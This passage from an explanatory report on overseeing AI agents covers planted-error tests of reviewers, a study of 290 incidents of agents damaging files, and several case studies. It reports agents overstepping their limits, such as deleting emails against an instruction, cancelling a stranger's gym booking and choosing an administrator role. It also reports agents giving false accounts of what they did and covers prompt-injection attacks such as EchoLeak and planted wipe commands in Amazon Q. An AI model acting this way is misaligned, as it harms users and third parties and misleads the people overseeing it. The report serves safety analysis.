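| Planted wrong actions | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments became rarer. The researchers favor the explanation that requests waited longer in a queue and were inspected for less time. Total time to a decision can therefore mislead, and a company should instead measure how long the request is open on the reviewer's screen. Even then, a long time may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can check a payment's recipient, amount and invoice in one second.

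If managers turn the rejection rate into a target, such as 5% of requests, reviewers can meet it by refusing harmless requests, which slows the work without protecting anyone.

Planted errors are the most direct measure because the company knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting proposed actions that are wrong but harmless, and intercepting any that the reviewer approves. For the email assistant, this could be a reply addressed to the wrong Maria, which the software would discard after the user pressed "send". The company would have to tell people that it runs such tests, or they might reasonably feel tricked.

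A useful test with planted errors takes time. If a reviewer sees 200 requests a day and one contains a planted error, she will see 20 planted errors in about a month of working days. If she catches 18 of them, her catch rate is 90%, but the plausible range is still about 68% to 99%. Results for a whole team will be more precise, but they can hide one person who approves everything.

Regularly planting errors may also change the behaviour the test measures. If 1 real request in 1,000 is harmful, planting one error in every 200 requests makes wrong requests about six times as common, and people may pay more attention when they find something wrong more often. That would benefit teams that keep using the test, but the results would make teams that don't use it look better than they are.

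Yu and colleagues suggest checks for code review that require fewer resources. Companies could rotate reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's requests, have a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and show reviewers how their approval rates have changed alongside the defects found later. The defect record is essential because approval rates would also rise if the agent had improved.

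## What incident reports show about approval and access limits

An approval log records how people answered a request, but usually not what happened to their files afterwards. That information has to come from reports by people whose agents did damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) collects 290 such reports in what it calls the first systematic study of agents misusing access to files. "YOLO mode" is a popular name for running an agent without approval prompts.

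### Damage to users' files

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues, which are public pages where users report software faults, account for 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They then labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and checked its output.

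Among the reports, the researchers counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These two counts add up to 111, which is 6 more than 105, so 6 reports must involve both problems.

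The researchers reproduce a Codex prompt that shows a dense line of code and lets the user answer yes and not be asked again about that type of command. Someone who can't read the code and chooses this answer could approve the first command without understanding it and later ones without seeing them.

Nobody looked at the action in the 74 reports with automatic approval alone, so these reports show what can happen without review, but not how well people review. The study also has no category for a person who saw a clear prompt and approved it anyway, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did. This probably happens to real users too, but people who write fault reports have more reason to blame the software than their own inattention, so review may have failed in more than 105 of the reports. The other 185 reports are not examples of successful review, because several products let an agent change anything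 in the project folder without asking, and some reports describe flaws that never affected a user.

The software's controls contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, more than users or models did. In 130 of these, fixed access rules were a poor fit for the task. Some were loose enough to let the agent do damage, while others got in the way until people turned them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Blocking an action by default doesn't help much if people enable it for one job and leave it on, so permission that expires with the task would be safer.

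Models failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the instruction from the context when it condensed a long session, so even a model that always follows instructions would not have followed it. Prompt injection contributed to the incident in only 21 reports, but the collection is mostly user complaints, so it will miss attacks that users don't notice. Cases that the victim never noticed typically involved credential theft, which security researchers reported.

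Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. About 42% of the reports of incidents and attacks involved harm outside the project folder, which the code's version history can't undo. The agent also often failed to warn users. In 68% of the reports that describe its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account.

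The researchers propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The user can review the actual changes at the end of a session instead of guessing the effect of each command. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In tests, agents detected and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and in the other three the changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

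Eleven tasks are a small test, and the final review still depends on the user's attention. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in finished work. With YoloFS, an unread change does no harm until someone accepts it. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it couldn't recall an email or restore a record in someone else's database.

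### Five cases

Individual incidents show in more detail how approval and access limits work together. For each one, it helps to ask whether the agent had an ability its task didn't need, whether anyone had to approve the action, whether software enforced the limit or someone only asked the agent to follow it, and whether anyone could undo the result.

*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files to answer questions about them. In the attack, which Aim Labs first described, an outsider sends the employee an email. When she later asks Copilot for sensitive information, the email makes Copilot's answer leak it to the outsider, even if she doesn't click on anything. Microsoft had installed a detector for prompt injection and restrictions on links and outside content, but the attack could get past them.

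In July 2025, a hacker added instructions to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that these were instructions to wipe users' computers, and that Amazon then included them in a public release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions in the system that builds the software. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token let the intruder change the public code, which an automatic process then included in the release.

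The planted code failed to run because of a syntax error, and Fortune (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that no customer resources were affected. So the attacker's mistake protected users who had installed the release. TMCnet's *Amazon Q Prompt Injection Attempt Exposes Risks in AI Development Tools* reports that the instructions also told the assistant to skip the user's confirmations, so approval prompts might not have protected these users.

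AWS replaced the token and withdrew the release. For some separate prompt injection weaknesses in Amazon Q and Kiro, another of its coding tools, it added human confirmation instead. The tools had run certain commands or actions without asking, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) lists updates that require a person to confirm these first. In Kiro, this requirement applies only in Supervised mode, not in Autopilot mode.

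No attacker was involved in the other three cases. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent software OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut down the processes.

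Yue said her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction, but she wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had earlier removed standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, also attributes the failure to the difference in inbox size. More weeks of testing would probably not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox doesn't fill the model's context. Success on small jobs may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can handle large ones, which matters for organisations that extend an agent's freedom step by step.

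OpenClaw later produced an apology and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval first. But this rule is still only text for the model to read, so it has the same basic weakness as the original instruction. According to PC Gamer, the word "stop" would reportedly have halted the agent, but Yue had sent longer variations. An emergency control that depends on exact wording isn't much use to someone in a panic. PC Gamer also raises the possibility that the episode wasn't real.

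The emails may not have been lost. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports the agent's own account that it moved them to the trash and the archive, from which a user can normally restore them.

In 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit destroyed a company's work during a 12-day experiment and then gave a false account of what it had done. Windows Central describes the loss as a code base, while Sotiropoulos describes it as a live database. The difference matters for recovery because a code project's version history doesn't restore a database. Windows Central doesn't report whether the agent had to ask for approval or whether the company got its work back.

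In August 2026, an Australian man the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. It booked places months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the gym's website displayed the limit but the underlying system didn't enforce it. Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place, calling this a test, and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

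There is reason for caution about this story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports considerable public scepticism. Accounts also differ on the details, and IBTimes UK says he took first place on the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but IBTimes UK says no regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack. The criminal offences that might apply require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a better place in the queue.

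The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice about the case the day after the story appeared. ASD (2026) treats it as specification gaming and advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks. That advice alone might not have helped, because booking a gym class looks low-risk and the danger came from how the agent did it. ASD also repeats the agencies' advice on narrow access and human approval, which fits this case better, and stresses approval where an agent deals with outside services or other users.

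| Case | Did the agent or system have access it didn't need? | Was approval required? | Was the limit enforced or only requested? | Could anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Partly: Copilot needed the files, but not a stranger's email alongside them | No | Enforced by filters, which failed | No, once the data had left |
| Amazon Q | Yes: the token's permissions were too broad | Release was automatic; the planted instructions skipped users' confirmations | Enforced too loosely | Nothing ran; deleted files might have been lost |
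| Inbox | Yes: making suggestions required only reading | Yes, according to the user's instruction | Only requested | Probably, from the trash and archive |
| Replit | Probably, if the experiment didn't need live data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gym | Yes: it could cancel other people's places | No approval reported | Displayed on the website but not enforced | Not by the agent |

### Which control would have helped

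Approval would probably have helped in the inbox and gym cases, since both users objected as soon as they learned what the agent had done. Yue had asked for a chance to approve. If the mail software had held back the first bulk deletion and shown her how many messages it covered, she would almost certainly have refused. A read-only credential would have worked just as well while the agent was making suggestions.

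In the gym case, the effect of an approval prompt would have depended largely on its wording. Andrew would probably have refused "Cancel another member's place", given that he tried to reverse the cancellation, but he might well have approved "Update waiting list". He would have had little reason to refuse the early bookings, because each would have looked like the one he had asked for. Only the gym's software could reliably enforce the booking limit, and it should also have checked whose place a user was cancelling. Andrew could have limited the agent to a tool that books classes and cancels only his own bookings.

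Approval probably could not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee wanted Copilot to read her files and answer her question, so she would have approved both steps. Narrower access could have helped if Copilot had excluded outsiders' emails when answering questions about confidential files, or if the software had blocked every connection from the answer to an outside address. Excluding outsiders' emails would make Copilot less useful, since employees often need to ask about mail from customers and suppliers.

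A reviewer at AWS might have missed the attacker's instructions in the Amazon Q release because, according to TMCnet, they were hidden in places that a routine code review was unlikely to examine closely. An access token with narrower permissions would have stopped the intruder at the start. A sandbox or a limited cloud credential would have protected the programmers who installed the release better than an approval prompt that the assistant could skip.

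Too little is known about the Replit case to judge whether human approval would have prevented the loss. If the experiment could have used a copy of the data, withholding access to the original would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did. An approval prompt that named the live database might also have prevented it. But over 12 days, the user might have seen that prompt after hundreds of harmless ones, much as Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command during a long session.

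These judgements all benefit from hindsight. A reader of the gym story already knows which request was harmful, whereas Andrew would have had to pick it out while thinking about something else. Hindsight affects the case for narrower access less, but someone still has to know in advance which permissions to remove. That was easy for an agent that only had to suggest deletions, but much harder for one that had to deal with a flawed booking system.

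### Actions that an automated reviewer stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company, where auto mode is the default for Claude Code:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude attempted to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs in progress.
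- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Claude then either found a safer approach or checked with the user. These near misses are useful because prevented incidents rarely become public. However, Anthropic chose the examples itself and didn't say how many similar actions got through. The examples also don't show that a person would have done worse, since an engineer who saw a prompt about two thousand pods might well have stopped to read it.

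Narrower access might have made the reviewer unnecessary in all three cases. A network rule could have blocked the public site, and the agent's credentials could have excluded other people's training jobs and the power to grant administrator roles. Anthropic may have had good reasons to give these agents broad access, since some of its engineers manage such systems. But when access is that broad, a single wrong decision by the reviewer can cause serious damage.

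Laboratories' agents also reached real systems during tests in 2026, including Hugging Face's in an internal OpenAI test, as SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports.

### What the reports leave out

Incident reports contain many failures of approval and access limits and almost none of their successes, so they don't show that approval usually fails. A user who refuses a harmful deletion has nothing to report on GitHub. Her refusal may remain in a log on her computer, but it won't appear in a collection of incidents. Access limits leave even less evidence, because an assistant without a tool for deleting mail may never propose a deletion for the user to refuse.

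Like the records behind OWASP's 2026 list, the 290 reports come without a count of all the actions that agents took. They include 97 about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. If people had used Claude Code for 10 million sessions and Cursor for 2 million, Claude Code would have 9.7 reports per million sessions and Cursor would have 18.5. These session counts are invented, and with the real ones either product could have the higher rate.

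The same gap affects the finding about automatic approval, which contributed to 80 of the 290 reports (28%). That share can't show whether automatic approval raises the risk, or by how much. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts off. If both figures described the same users, a session without prompts would be only slightly more likely to lead to a report than a session with them. But they describe different users, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and include flaws that nobody had encountered in use.

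Publicity further skews the incident reports. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed, surely in part because her job is to make AI safe. An accountant who lost the same emails might have restored them from the trash and told nobody. In the file study, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. The share among all agents' mistakes is likely lower, because minor and reversible errors are probably the most underreported.
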